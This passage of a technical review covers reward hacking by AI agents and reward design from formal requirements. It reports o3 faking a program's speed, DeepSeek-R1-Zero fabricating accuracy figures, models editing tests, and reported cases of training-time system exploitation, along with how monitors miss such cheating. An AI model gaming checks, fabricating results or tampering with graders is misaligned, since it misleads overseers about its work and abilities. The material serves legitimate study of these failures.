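The agents in these tasks could not see the hidden tests, but in many evaluations the agent can access the scoring program. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes such a case, involving OpenAI's model o3. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had tried to make its tasks hard to cheat on. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The controlled variable was the speed of a correct program, and the readings were a measured time and a comparison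 with a known answer. o3's program found the answer that the scoring system had already calculated, instead of calculating it, and also interfered with the timing, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast.

The rate of reward hacking depended heavily on the tasks. METR found it in 0.7% of o3's runs on one collection of tasks, HCAST, and more than 43 times as often on another, RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually did it in every run. METR suggests that the rate may have been higher on RE-Bench because o3 could see the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and perhaps drew o3's attention to that option. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder and the software around the model was different, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

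METR also tried adding instructions to one RE-Bench task, with 20 runs for each version, and counted how often o3's first response included a plan to hack the score. Rogero reproduces the results as percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Instruction added to the task | Runs with a plan to hack, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 19 |
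| Do not cheat | 16 |
| Do not reward hack | 14 |
| The work will help research on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 14 |

None of the instructions came close to solving the problem. With so few runs, differences of two or three could easily be chance, so the table doesn't show that any of them helped or hurt.

By contrast, METR knows of only one case in which a person attempting its tasks hacked the score this way, although people earned more for higher scores. People had easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, and METR occasionally saw them do so.

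### Tasks that no honest program can pass

Zhong and colleagues measured how often models cheat without judging each run. They took ordinary programming tasks and altered the tests to contradict the written specification. In the "one-off" version, they changed one expected answer, and in the "conflicting" version, they added a test that required a different answer from an existing one. They told the models to follow the specification and not to edit the tests. Any program that passed must therefore have violated the instructions, so the pass rate measures how often the models cheated.

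ImpossibleBench measures how often language models pass unit tests that contradict a task's written specification, which a model can do only by violating the specification. It includes 103 tasks from self-contained programming puzzles and 349 from real software projects with many files. The one-off version of each task changes the expected output of one test to a wrong value, and the conflicting version adds a test that contradicts an existing one. On tasks from real projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting versions. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions of the puzzles.

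The wording of the prompt mattered much more here than in METR's experiment. On the conflicting puzzles, GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time when the prompt only asked for a correct function and forbade changes to the tests. Under the strictest prompt, which told them to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, GPT-5 cheated in 1% of tasks and o3 in 33%. The effect was weaker on real projects, where GPT-5's cheating rate was 66% with a looser prompt and 54% with a strict one.

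A further change let the models end a task by submitting a phrase that asked for human help. On the conflicting tasks from real projects, this cut cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. METR's instructions forbade o3 to cheat without offering an alternative, which may be part of the reason those instructions had so little effect.

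Hiding the tests from the models brought successful cheating close to zero but made the models worse at the original, honest tasks. Read-only access restored their performance on those tasks, though the programs they wrote could still detect that they were being tested and behave differently.

The experimenters created the contradiction and left the models no honest way to pass, so these rates do not estimate how often the models would cheat at work. Some cases are also less clear than the design suggests. Claude Opus 4.1 once kept an outdated setting because a test expected it, and explained this as compatibility with older software. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task. A human programmer might also wonder whether the test or the specification was out of date, although the instructions specified which to follow.

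### Shortcuts when an honest route exists

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models as agents on tasks they could complete honestly, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. The environment had weaknesses of the kind found in ordinary evaluations, such as a scoring script in the agent's workspace. The instructions did not mention cheating or monitoring. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 took no shortcuts on the standard tasks, while o3 took them in 11.8% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%.

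In one example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a model and report the model's accuracy. It read the checking script and found that the script checked for plausible figures and a model file but never opened the file. It then made up the figures and submitted an empty file. The automated check accepted the submission, and only a separate recalculation on hidden data exposed the deception.

In another case, o3 had to search a large log for certain identifiers. It came across a file of the grader's data that contained them and copied them from there. The answers were correct, so o3 met the objective if the controlled variable is the list of identifiers. If the user wants a method that will also work on next week's log, o3 did not provide one. Thaman scores correctness separately from the use of shortcuts, so his shortcut rates don't measure how often the results were wrong.

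Thaman made the honest work harder without changing the available shortcuts, by adding data, tightening time limits and making the checks stricter. All 13 models then took shortcuts more often, including the two that had taken none before, which reached rates of 1.8% and 1.2%. This fits the example of the radiator and the lamp, where the lamp becomes more attractive as the radiator's cost rises. But Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of easier tasks. They suggest that even a shortcut through a complicated project takes time to work out. A more difficult task can therefore make cheating harder as well as honest work.

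Changes to the environment helped more than METR's instructions had. Thaman moved the scoring program out of the agent's reach, removed files the agent did not need, varied intermediate results and checked each step. Together these changes cut the average rate of shortcuts from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. No single change brought the rate of shortcuts below 3.8%. He expects such defences to become less effective as models get better at finding subtle weaknesses.

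### What training contributes

Most of these experiments tested finished models, so they don't show whether training on a score caused the behaviour. Thaman's best evidence comes from comparing two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and initial training. DeepSeek-V3, which then learned mainly from example answers, took shortcuts 0.6% of the time, compared with 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight to reinforcement learning. The gap was similar in all four kinds of task. Because all of the models' later training differed, Thaman treats the comparison as strong evidence of an association, not as a clean test of reinforcement learning.

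The results are at least what one would expect from training on a reward, since the update makes a shortcut more likely if it scores well. Rogero cites evidence of this from the Qwen team at Alibaba. The team's agents had used certain commands to find answers online, and when the team blocked those commands, the agents looked for others.

In a 2025 study, Anthropic examined models that learned to hack their reward in programming tasks of the kind it uses in real training. According to Rogero's summary, learning to hack sharply increased other unwanted behaviour, including deception and sabotage of safety research. Later training on human feedback removed the problem from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable worked better, though the reason is not well understood and later work has found gaps in the method.

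The models in such studies may not have discovered the weaknesses without help. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) follows the Anthropic study in telling models about the weaknesses, either in the prompt or through documents they read in earlier training. It then trains small models for 500 steps on a score from a weak evaluator and uses a strict evaluator only to check them. This design can show what happens once a model knows about a weakness, but it provides little evidence of how often models find one by themselves.

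Some cases arose in real training without such help. Rogero reports that OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain control of it. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July 2026. It fixed the weaknesses and continued training, but within days the models found another way in. They then attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests.

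In a harmless case, OpenAI trained a model to have a "nerdy" personality, using a second model as the judge. The judge happened to score answers higher when they mentioned creatures such as goblins, so the trained model mentioned them more. Its answers then became part of the training data for later models, which also mentioned goblins excessively. The trained model raised its score by producing more of what the judge overrated, without interfering with the judge.

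### Results from 2026

By June 2026 cheating was common enough to make one capability measurement almost meaningless. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tried with the same software. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The result depended on how METR treated the runs with cheating:

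| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Discard | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR does not regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR writes that it did not change its conclusions in response. In a document on GPT-5.6 quoted by R&D World, OpenAI acknowledged instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results.

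Claude Mythos Preview hacked impossible tasks less often than an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic figures reported in *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card. On a set of impossible coding problems, Mythos Preview hacked 37.5%, or 20.0% when a prompt told it not to, compared with 45.0% and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, the same kind of prompt lowered the rate for Mythos Preview from 13.3% to 3.8%, but the rate for Opus 4.6 was higher with the prompt (31.6%) than without it (24.0%).

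Other rates from 2026 are higher. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and judged that seven leading agents hacked the reward in 57.1% of runs. Asking the agents to make sure their results were valid lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and the agents often submitted work they had identified as invalid. Rogero cites an audit by Cursor, which makes programming software, of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on a well-known set of programming problems. The auditing model classified 63% of the successful solutions as retrieved from a known answer instead of derived. As with o3's log search, the retrieved solutions could be good software, but they inflated the estimate of the model's ability.

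The worst behaviour, at least, seems to be less common in everyday use. Rogero describes a study in which the research organisation Transluce examined real conversations with coding agents. Transluce found high rates of exaggerated success and weakened checks, but classified just under 2% of the conversations as severe.

### How common each failure is

These numbers can't be averaged into one rate of reward hacking, because they count different things:

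| Evidence | Could the agent succeed honestly? | Where the weakness came from | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, o3 on HCAST | Yes | Overlooked by the designers | 0.7% of runs |
| Thaman, standard tasks | Yes | Copied from common practice | 0% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the model |
| *BAITBENCH* | Yes | Planted | 57.1% of runs |
| Zhong and colleagues, GPT-5 on conflicting tasks from real projects | No | Planted contradiction | 54% of tasks |

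Experimenters planted the weaknesses behind the two highest rates. *BAITBENCH* describes its figure as a lower bound on how often agents pursue such strategies when they are available. That may hold for its own tasks, but planted shortcuts could be more obvious than most real ones.

Many of the reported cheating rates are too low because some cases go undetected. METR compared two ways of finding suspicious runs, looking for unusually high scores and using a monitoring model. Among five confirmed cases from an older model, the two methods agreed on two, and each missed at least one that the other caught. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, monitors detected 86% to 89% of cheating on the puzzles but only 42% to 65% on the larger projects.

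How often agents change the measurement rather than exploit what it misjudges also depends on the setting. Thaman classifies 19% of the shortcuts as tampering with the scoring code or its data. Most of the others did not alter the scoring, such as inventing intermediate results (31%) or using leaked information (24%). If the 19% share applies to the average shortcut rate of 6.5%, agents tampered in about one run in 80. This estimate may be too high, because Thaman classifies a run with several kinds of shortcut as tampering if tampering was one of them.

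Tampering was far more common when the tests were editable and no legitimate program could pass them. In the conflicting tasks from real projects, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder did more than 79% of their cheating by editing the tests. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on half of these tasks, so it edited the tests in about 40% of them. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, including programs that gave special answers to the tests and objects that compared as equal to anything. The last method is hard to classify because the test file stays the same but its comparison becomes meaningless.

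In the tasks by Zhao and colleagues, where agents could not reach the hidden tests, nearly all of the difference came from software that the visible tests overrated. The evidence suggests that overrated work is the more common failure when agents can satisfy the measurement honestly, and that tampering becomes common when they can reach the measurement and have no other way to satisfy it. Badly chosen variables are harder to count because the tests in these studies usually stand for a specification that the researchers treat as correct. If that specification misstated what users needed, the error would not show up in any of the rates.

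Even a single piece of code can be hard to place in one category. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), also from the Qwen team, describes an agent repairing a library for dates and times. The agent noticed that the visible tests used the default conversion factors and wrote its program around that case. Whether it overfit the tests or correctly inferred what they require depends on how people will use the library.

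Studies also disagree about whether more capable models do worse. Zhong and colleagues generally found that stronger models cheated more, except within the Claude family, while Zhao and colleagues found that stronger models had smaller gaps. Both findings can be true because the tasks differ. Cheating on an impossible test takes skill that weaker models may lack, whereas a weaker model building a database may leave a large gap because it can't make the parts work together.

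### What the cases show about agents' goals

METR points out that the models receive no reward during its evaluations, so their behaviour is at most evidence of what they learned in training. That could be a goal of scoring well or habits that used to raise the score. The same doubt applied to the thermostat that had learned to use one particular lamp.

METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans matched the user's intentions, and it answered "no" every time, though on some other tasks it reliably answered "yes". In Thaman's study, models with visible reasoning explicitly justified 72% of their shortcuts, usually as efficient or practical. These results rule out simple ignorance of the user's wishes in many cases. They don't establish what objective the models were pursuing, since written reasoning may leave out what influenced the choice.

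The option to ask for help is more informative. Asking for help ended the task without a pass, so an agent that cared only about passing would never have done it. GPT-5 asked often enough to cut its cheating from 54% to 9%, so it had not learned to pursue passing tests above all else, at least in that setting. Claude Opus 4.1 mostly kept cheating, but a strong habit of finishing tasks could also explain that.

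To separate the explanations, an experiment must change what the agent believes about its score. Rogero describes one in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, trained o3 to hold certain beliefs about what users, developers and the grading program preferred. They then gave it tasks in which the grader's preference conflicted with human instructions. The model strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so as its training progressed. This is closer to evidence of a goal than any count of exploits, because the model followed the grader's preference after researchers had changed what it believed that preference was. The finding covers only one model, whose beliefs about the grader came from the researchers' training.

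## Rewards generated from formal requirements

Popov and colleagues wrote their robot arm's reward for "grasping" by hand, and the arm earned it in ways they had not intended. Designers can instead write the requirement in a formal language and have a program turn it into a reward. This prevents some mistakes in translating the requirement into a number, but the program still needs input at every step about which parts of the requirement are true.

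### From a sentence to a payment

Take the requirement "whenever the water is high, the pump is on at the next step", for a pump that drains a mine. Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about what happens over time. In it, the requirement becomes

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{high} \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,\text{on}).$$

$\mathbf{G}$ means "at every step" and $\mathbf{X}$ means "at the next step". The propositions "high" and "on" are true or false at each step. Letier and van Lamsweerde write the same goal with a double arrow and a circle. They class such a goal as unrealizable by a controller that cannot monitor the water.

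A reward that depends only on the present state cannot express this requirement, because whether an idle pump is a fault at step 3 depends on the water at step 2. A reward machine adds memory. It is a small automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them, that reads the propositions at each step and outputs a reward with each move. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* that once the agent also tracks the machine's state, the reward again depends only on the present, so standard training algorithms apply.

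The pump needs a machine with three states:

| Machine state | What is true at this step | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Water not high | Clear |
| Clear | Water high | Pump due |
| Pump due | Pump on, water not high | Clear |
| Pump due | Pump on, water high | Pump due |
| Pump due | Pump off | Broken |
| Broken | Anything | Broken |

All moves pay 0 until the episode ends. The last move then pays 1, or 0 if the machine is in "Broken".

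Suppose "high" means a depth of at least 2 metres, and "on" means at least half of full power. In the five steps below, the water is high at steps 2 and 3 and the pump is on at steps 3 and 4. The machine goes from "Clear" to "Pump due" at step 2, stays there at step 3, and returns to "Clear" at step 4. The run earns a reward of 1.

| Step | Depth (m) | Water high? | Degree of "high" | Pump power | Graded score for the previous step |
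|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | No | 0.1 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 2.2 | Yes | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.6 | Yes | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1.8 | No | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1.4 | No | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |

The last three columns belong to a graded version of the reward. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, let a proposition be true to a degree between 0 and 1. Here the degree of "high" rises evenly from 0 at 1 metre to 1 at 3 metres, and the degree of "on" is the pump's power. Under their rules, "not" subtracts a value from 1, "or" takes the larger of two values, and "at every step" takes the smallest value over the run. "If high, then on" is the same as "not high, or on", so with $h_t$ for the degree of "high" and $p_t$ for the pump's power, the score is

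$$\min_{t=1,\dots,4}\; \max(1-h_t,\; p_{t+1}).$$

At step 2 the water is high to a degree of 0.6, and at the next step the pump runs at 0.7, so step 2 scores $\max(0.4,\,0.7) = 0.7$. Step 5 has no score because no step follows it. The run's score is the lowest of the other four, 0.6. A graded monitor can reward the agent with the lowest score so far at every step, which gives it feedback long before the episode ends.

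With these thresholds, a run that breaks the requirement never scores above 0.5. But the graded reward also depends on behaviour that the requirement doesn't restrict. The final 0.6 comes from step 5, when the pump was off after a depth of 1.8 metres, although the requirement doesn't apply at that depth. A pump that runs at full power all the time would score 1, so training on this reward would favour constant pumping unless another term penalises energy use.

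### The labelling function

The machine and the formula both use propositions, which must first be labelled true or false. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a labelling function that maps each transition in the environment to the set of propositions that hold for it. Under this definition, "high" refers to the actual water level. But a program in a real mine can only compare a level sensor's reading with 2 metres. The label therefore depends on the sensing relation, IN in the four-variable model, which the formula does not include.

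Under Patcas and colleagues' test, labels computed from readings are always right only if all the states that could produce a given reading share the same label. With any sensor error, some readings near 2 metres fail this test, as some did near the reactor's setpoints.

Larger errors can reverse the reward. The next table uses the same depths as before, with at most one wrong reading. In the last two rows, the pump is also a step late, so it is still off at step 3. (A late pump would leave the water somewhat higher afterwards, but keeping the depths fixed makes the rows easier to compare.)

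| Pump at step 3 | Wrong reading | Requirement | Yes-or-no reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | None | Met | 1 | 0.6 |
| On | Step 4 reads 2.6 m instead of 1.8 m | Met | 0 | 0.2 |
| Off | None | Broken | 0 | 0.4 |
| Off | Step 2 reads 1.4 m instead of 2.2 m | Broken | 1 | 0.6 |

A false "high" at step 4 makes the machine require the pump at step 5, so a controller that did everything right receives no reward. With a missed "high" at step 2, the late controller receives the same reward as the punctual one does with correct readings. If the designers also penalize energy use, the late controller receives more. A controller might learn to cause the error. For example, if the sensor hangs beside the pump's intake, where pumping lowers the water first, a short burst of pumping could bring the reading below 2 metres while the rest of the mine floods.

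Graded rewards cope better with small errors than yes-or-no rewards do. None of the rules for combining degrees magnifies an error, so if every degree is within 0.05 of its true value, the final score is too. A sensor error of 0.1 metres changes the degree of "high" by at most 0.05. Everitt and colleagues' argument for bounded errors then implies that a controller maximising this graded reward would score at most 0.1 below the best possible true score. The same sensor error could change the yes-or-no reward from 1 to 0 whenever the water was near 2 metres. However, the wrong readings in the table are off by 0.8 metres, and the graded reward offers little protection against errors that large.

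### Checking a reward before training

Designers who write a reward as an automaton can check it for mistakes before training. In *MOVEMO*, Mallozzi, Pardo and colleagues (2018) wrote the reward for a simulated racing car as six automata with 21 states in total, covering goals such as staying in the middle of the road, keeping to 100 km/h and avoiding damage. They then used a model checker, a program that searches all the states a model can reach, to test whether the reward had the properties they wanted. For example, the reward for speed had to be negative whenever the car was on a straight and more than 10 km/h below the target speed. The checker produces a counterexample when a property fails, which helped them find several mistakes.

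The car had to learn to complete 20 laps. This took an average of 2.1 hours over 100 repetitions with the checked reward, and 3.4 hours with a short formula from earlier work. The car was in the centre of the road 84% of the time with the checked reward and 61% with the formula. With other cars on the track, the checked reward saved less time (12.0 hours against 13.1), and the car got stuck more often than with the formula (37% of the time against 30%). The checking itself may have contributed little to the gains, because the checked reward also contained much more detail about driving and explicitly rewarded the car for being in the centre.

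A property can also hold for the wrong reason. Mallozzi and colleagues wanted the total reward to be positive when the car was central, undamaged and within 10 km/h of its target speed. As printed, their formula requires the speed error to be below 10 and the car to be more than 10 km/h below its target. If "speed error" means how far the car is below its target speed, no state meets both conditions, and the property would hold for any reward.

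MoVEMo does not distinguish quantities from readings of them. The checker compares the reward with variables such as the car's distance from the middle of the track, which the simulator supplies correctly. Mallozzi and colleagues know of the danger and mention a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no dirt and learns to disable its vision. But that reward would also pass a model checker if the property being checked were about the dirt the robot sees.

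### Ranking requirements

Most tasks have several requirements, which may conflict. A common way to rank them is to put safety first, then the target, then comfort. In the mine, the water must never reach 3 metres (safety), it should be below 2 metres (target), and the pump should not keep switching on and off (comfort). If each requirement has a score $s$ between 0 and 1, designers can measure progress by multiplying each score by the scores of everything more important:

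$$\Phi = s_{\text{safety}} + s_{\text{safety}}\,s_{\text{target}} + s_{\text{safety}}\,s_{\text{target}}\,s_{\text{comfort}}.$$

Smooth switching then earns no reward when the mine is flooded. The agent gets a basic reward for reaching the target, plus a bonus of $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. Adalat and Belardinelli cite a 1999 proof that a bonus of this form doesn't change which policy is best.

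This scheme doesn't distinguish the actual water from the sensor's reading either. If the sensor misses a flood, the safety score is 1 instead of 0, and because the scores are multiplied, the target and comfort scores then count too. The form of the bonus limits the damage. Without discounting, the bonuses over an episode add up to the last value of $\Phi$ minus the first, even if $\Phi$ was computed from faulty readings. A sensor fault that starts and ends in the middle of an episode may confuse the learner for a while, but it cancels out of the total, unlike an error in the basic reward.

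### Graded monitors in practice

Adalat and Belardinelli compared their yes-or-no and graded monitors with the hand-written rewards for 12 simulated tasks. They judged the agents by a separate measure of task completion that the agents never received. The graded monitor did better than the yes-or-no monitor in 11 tasks. The largest difference was in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a two-part pendulum. Task completion there was 95% with the graded monitor and 5% with the yes-or-no monitor, probably because a reward that arrives only on success gives the agent very little to learn from. The exception was Frozen Lake, a small grid world, where the yes-or-no monitor led 62% to 59%.

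The hand-written rewards still gave the best results in nine of the 12 tasks. In Island Navigation, a grid world, the completion rate was 97% with the hand-written reward and 77% with the graded monitor. Adalat and Belardinelli note that they computed labels only from what the agent could observe, while hand-written rewards sometimes use more information. This difference may explain part of the gap, but the experiment does not isolate its effect.

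So they recognise that a reward can draw on more than the agent's observations, but they treat this as a choice about what the labelling function covers and do not model sensor error. They also prove that the monitor's output always equals the formula's value on the sequence of labels it receives, so the proof would also hold for the wrong labels in the mine.

When rewards are generated from formal requirements, an agent that breaks a safety formula receives zero reward or a fixed penalty for the rest of the episode, so it cannot make up for a dangerous act later. A single false alarm has the same effect. If a sensor falsely reports a breach in 1% of steps, independently each time, a faultless controller would be penalised in about 63% of 100-step episodes.

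### From goal models to reward functions

In *GO4RES*, Chan, Zilberman and Cheng (2026) build rewards from the goal models of requirements engineering, in particular those of the KAOS method. They split a goal such as "park the rover" into smaller ones until a component of the system can measure each one. They then traverse the resulting tree to combine the measurements into a single formula, with a weight for each goal. This makes it easy to trace any term of the reward to the goal it serves, and to change priorities without editing code. They demonstrate the construction for a parking rover and a spacecraft antenna, but do not report how well agents trained on such rewards perform.

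In the GO4RES model, the goal that the rover is centred in its parking spot becomes the distance between the spot and the rover's GPS coordinates. Letier and van Lamsweerde would have added an accuracy goal linking the rover's actual position to those coordinates, and made some component responsible for it. GO4RES has no such step, but it lets designers give less weight to a sensor they trust less, which at least allows for wrong readings.

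The rover example shows how badly a weight can stand in for a statement about accuracy. Training minimises the score, so being close to an obstacle should raise it. The rover has a radar and a LiDAR, which measures distance with a laser and works poorly in fog. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest a weight of 0.3 for the LiDAR and 1 for the radar, and their formula takes the smaller of

$$0.3\,(1-d_{\text{lidar}}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1-d_{\text{radar}},$$

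where both distances are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose an obstacle is at a distance of 0.1. The radar measures this correctly, but the LiDAR, in fog, reports 0.8. The two terms are 0.06 and 0.9, so the penalty is only 0.06, and it comes from the sensor that the designers trust less. Lowering the LiDAR's weight further would make its term even smaller and give it more influence over the result.

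### What agents do with uncertain labels

None of these methods lets the agent account for labels that may be wrong. Li and colleagues studied unreliable labels. In their experiments, the reward during training came from the true labels, but the agent had to estimate the reward machine's state from imperfect ones. They compared three ways of making this estimate, first in a small game where a robot must dig up gold and take it to a depot. Four cells contain gold and two contain worthless iron pyrite, but the robot has only a probability of gold for each cell.

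- The *naive* method treats a proposition as true if its probability is at least 50%. One of the pyrite cells had a probability of 0.6. The agent typically dug there and went straight to the depot.
- *Independent belief updating* keeps the probabilities but treats every label as fresh evidence. After $k$ digs in a cell with a 0.3 probability of gold, it arrives at $1-0.7^k$, which is 0.51 after two digs and 0.83 after five. The true probability is still 0.3, because the cell either has gold or it doesn't. This agent dug in the same cells over and over.
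- *Temporal dependency modelling* estimates the machine's state from the whole history, so it can take into account that repeated labels may share one error. This agent dug in several different cells.

The same weaknesses appeared in harder tasks. In a driving task, the agent had only a forward-facing camera, so it could not see the traffic light when it entered the junction in reverse. The naive agent often reversed through red lights, which was faster. In a cleaning task, the agent could not see the kitchen from the entrance hall. The agent with independent updating often stayed in the hall while its estimated probability that the chores were already done kept rising.

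In all four domains, temporal dependency modelling did nearly as well as an agent with access to the true labels, while an agent that had memory but did not use the reward machine made little progress. The simpler methods also learned good policies in one task, where a robot car had to touch a pillar of a given colour. The labels were least certain near the distance at which a pillar counts as touched, and the car could remove the doubt by driving closer.

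These agents failed even though they were rewarded correctly, like the thermostat that trains on the room's true temperature but cannot tell whether the lamp is on. The naive driver got a penalty for running a red light, but only later, when it returned home, and its own record of the task did not show the violation. If the reward had also come from the naive labels, the pyrite would have earned the full reward, and a more careful agent would have had no advantage in training. Li and colleagues leave training without true rewards to future work. Their best method also needs examples with the true state of the machine, so someone must still have accurate labels at some point.

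Parac and colleagues learn the reward machine itself from uncertain labels. They show how little even a good sensor can establish about a rare event. A robot moves around a grid of 108 cells, two of which have a coffee machine. Its coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, both when there is a machine and when there isn't. If the sensor fires, the probability that the robot is really at a coffee machine is

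$$\frac{0.99\cdot\frac{2}{108}}{0.99\cdot\frac{2}{108}+0.01\cdot\frac{106}{108}} \approx 0.65.$$

The other 106 cells produce so many false alarms between them that about a third of all detections are wrong.

The method draws many label sequences from such probabilities, then searches for a simple machine that fits as many of the likely ones as it can. It learns a new machine when the agent's experience no longer seems to fit the current one. In tests at various noise levels, its agents did about as well as agents with hand-written machines, and better than agents that relied on a recurrent neural network for memory.

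Two assumptions limit this result. The agent always knows for certain when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded, for instance because a person judges the outcome accurately, so the noise affects only the labels during the episode. The method also draws each step's label independently. If the coffee sensor fires twice in the same cell, about 88% of the sampled sequences contain at least one real coffee, even if a single fault makes the sensor fire there every time. The same error kept the mining robot digging in one place.

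### Perception contracts

Instead of giving the agent a better estimate, engineers can work out how wrong an estimate may be before the system fails. A perception contract does this for a learned component, such as a neural network that estimates a quantity from camera images. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines it as a map $M$ that gives, for each true state $x$, a set of values that the component may output. Let $R$ be the set of states in which the system must stay, and $E'$ the range of conditions, such as lighting, that the contract covers. The contract has to meet two conditions:

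- The component's actual output is in $M(x)$ for every state in $R$ and every condition in $E'$.
- If the system is in $R$ and the controller acts on any value in $M(x)$, the system stays in $R$.

In terms of the four-variable model, $M$ is an IN relation for a learned sensor. The second condition is "demonic" because it must hold for every output the component might produce.

The mine can illustrate how the numbers work. Suppose a network estimates the depth from a camera, and the pump runs when the estimate is 2 metres or more. The water rises by at most 0.4 metres per step with the pump off, and falls by at most 0.2 metres with it on. The true depth must stay between 0.5 metres, below which the pump runs dry, and 3 metres. A suitable contract is

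$$M(x) = [\,x-0.6,\; x+1.3\,].$$

If the pump is off, the estimate is below 2 metres, so the true depth is below 2.6 metres and cannot pass 3 metres in the next step. If the pump is on, the estimate is at least 2 metres, so the true depth is at least 0.7 metres and cannot fall below 0.5 metres. The network's estimate can therefore be up to 0.6 metres too low or 1.3 metres too high without the depth leaving these limits.

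This contract allows many wrong labels. At a true depth of 2.5 metres, the network may output 1.9, which counts as "not high". The pump then stays off, but the depth stays within its limits. The same error violates the original requirement that the pump must be on one step after the water is high. How much error is acceptable therefore depends on the requirement.

*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applies contracts to two more demanding systems, an aircraft that lands with the help of cameras and a drone that flies through a series of gates. The paper's algorithm refines a contract using both test data and the safety requirement. The result gives the conditions under which the aircraft can touch down safely. The analysis can also reveal conditions that may make the system unsafe, such as a low sun.

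A controller can also use a contract at run time. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) trains a map in the opposite direction, from an estimate to its possible error, so that the controller can allow for that error. The 2026 work on correcting perception similarly starts from the preimage of a contract, the set of true states that could have produced the current estimate, and then applies what it calls a risk heuristic. For the pump, an estimate of 1.6 metres could mean any true depth from 0.5 to 2.2 metres. A cautious controller might assume 2.2 and start the pump.

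But a pump started as a precaution against flooding could run dry if the true depth is only 0.5 metres. Suppose the designers want both the original pump rule and the 0.5-metre limit. At an estimate of 1.6 metres, the pump must be on if the water is at 2.2 metres and off if it is at 0.5. The preimage of this estimate is the set $S(i)$ from the four-variable model. Neither on nor off is right for every depth in that set, so no heuristic can meet both requirements from this estimate alone.

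For learned controllers, contracts are better than measurements of average error. Training can steer a controller towards states where errors favour it, and a contract covers these along with every other state in $R$. It does not cover conditions outside $E'$. If engineers tested the network in clear water, and the pump stirs up mud when it runs hard, the controller can create conditions the contract does not cover. The engineers would have to include muddy water in $E'$ or show that the controller cannot cloud the camera's view.

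## Rewards based on estimated states and independent measurements

A perception contract limits how wrong an estimate may be. Designers can also reward a controller for the estimated state of the room instead of the reading, or collect evidence about the room from a place the controller cannot affect. Chemical plants combine estimated states with independent measurements.

### Soft sensors in a control loop

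Inferential control means regulating a quantity through an estimate of it, and plants use it when the quantity takes too long to measure. According to Lawrence and colleagues, staff may sample a product's quality only once every 8-hour shift, or once a day. Between samples, a soft sensor estimates the quality from temperatures, pressures and flow rates.

To build one, engineers choose inputs known to affect the product, remove faulty records, and discard readings with no matching laboratory result. They fit a model, usually a linear one at first, to part of the data and test it on the rest. If it does well, they run it in the plant and compare its estimates with laboratory results for a while. They use it as the measuring device in a control loop only after this comparison.

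This trial can't show how accurate the estimates will be once a controller acts on them. Suppose that in the old records purity rose by one percentage point for every degree of temperature, and the soft sensor learned this relationship. A controller rewarded for estimated purity would keep raising the temperature, even after the product had begun to break down. Lawrence and colleagues warn that a soft sensor built from data on one operating condition may do badly in another.

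Engineers often correct the estimates by bias updating, which shifts them towards the laboratory's results. If the laboratory finds 93% where the soft sensor gave 95%, engineers can subtract 2 percentage points from later estimates. This removes a steady error at the next sample, but an error that grows with temperature comes back as soon as the controller raises the temperature again.

Engineers who use a soft sensor to estimate purity assume that purity keeps the same relation to the other measurements in every condition the controller brings about, and that the laboratory's measurements are accurate. These assumptions replace the assumption that some quick, cheap instrument measures purity. There is little published evidence on how well soft sensors work in daily use. Of the 534 publications that Lawrence and colleagues classified, 414 used industrial data but only 13 reported industrial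 use, though companies may not publish everything they do.

Control engineers often define the cost on the true state and have the controller minimise its expected value. If the cost is the squared distance of the room's temperature $T$ from 20 degrees, and the estimator gives $T$ a mean of $m$ and a variance of $v$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,[(T-20)^2] = (m-20)^2 + v.$$

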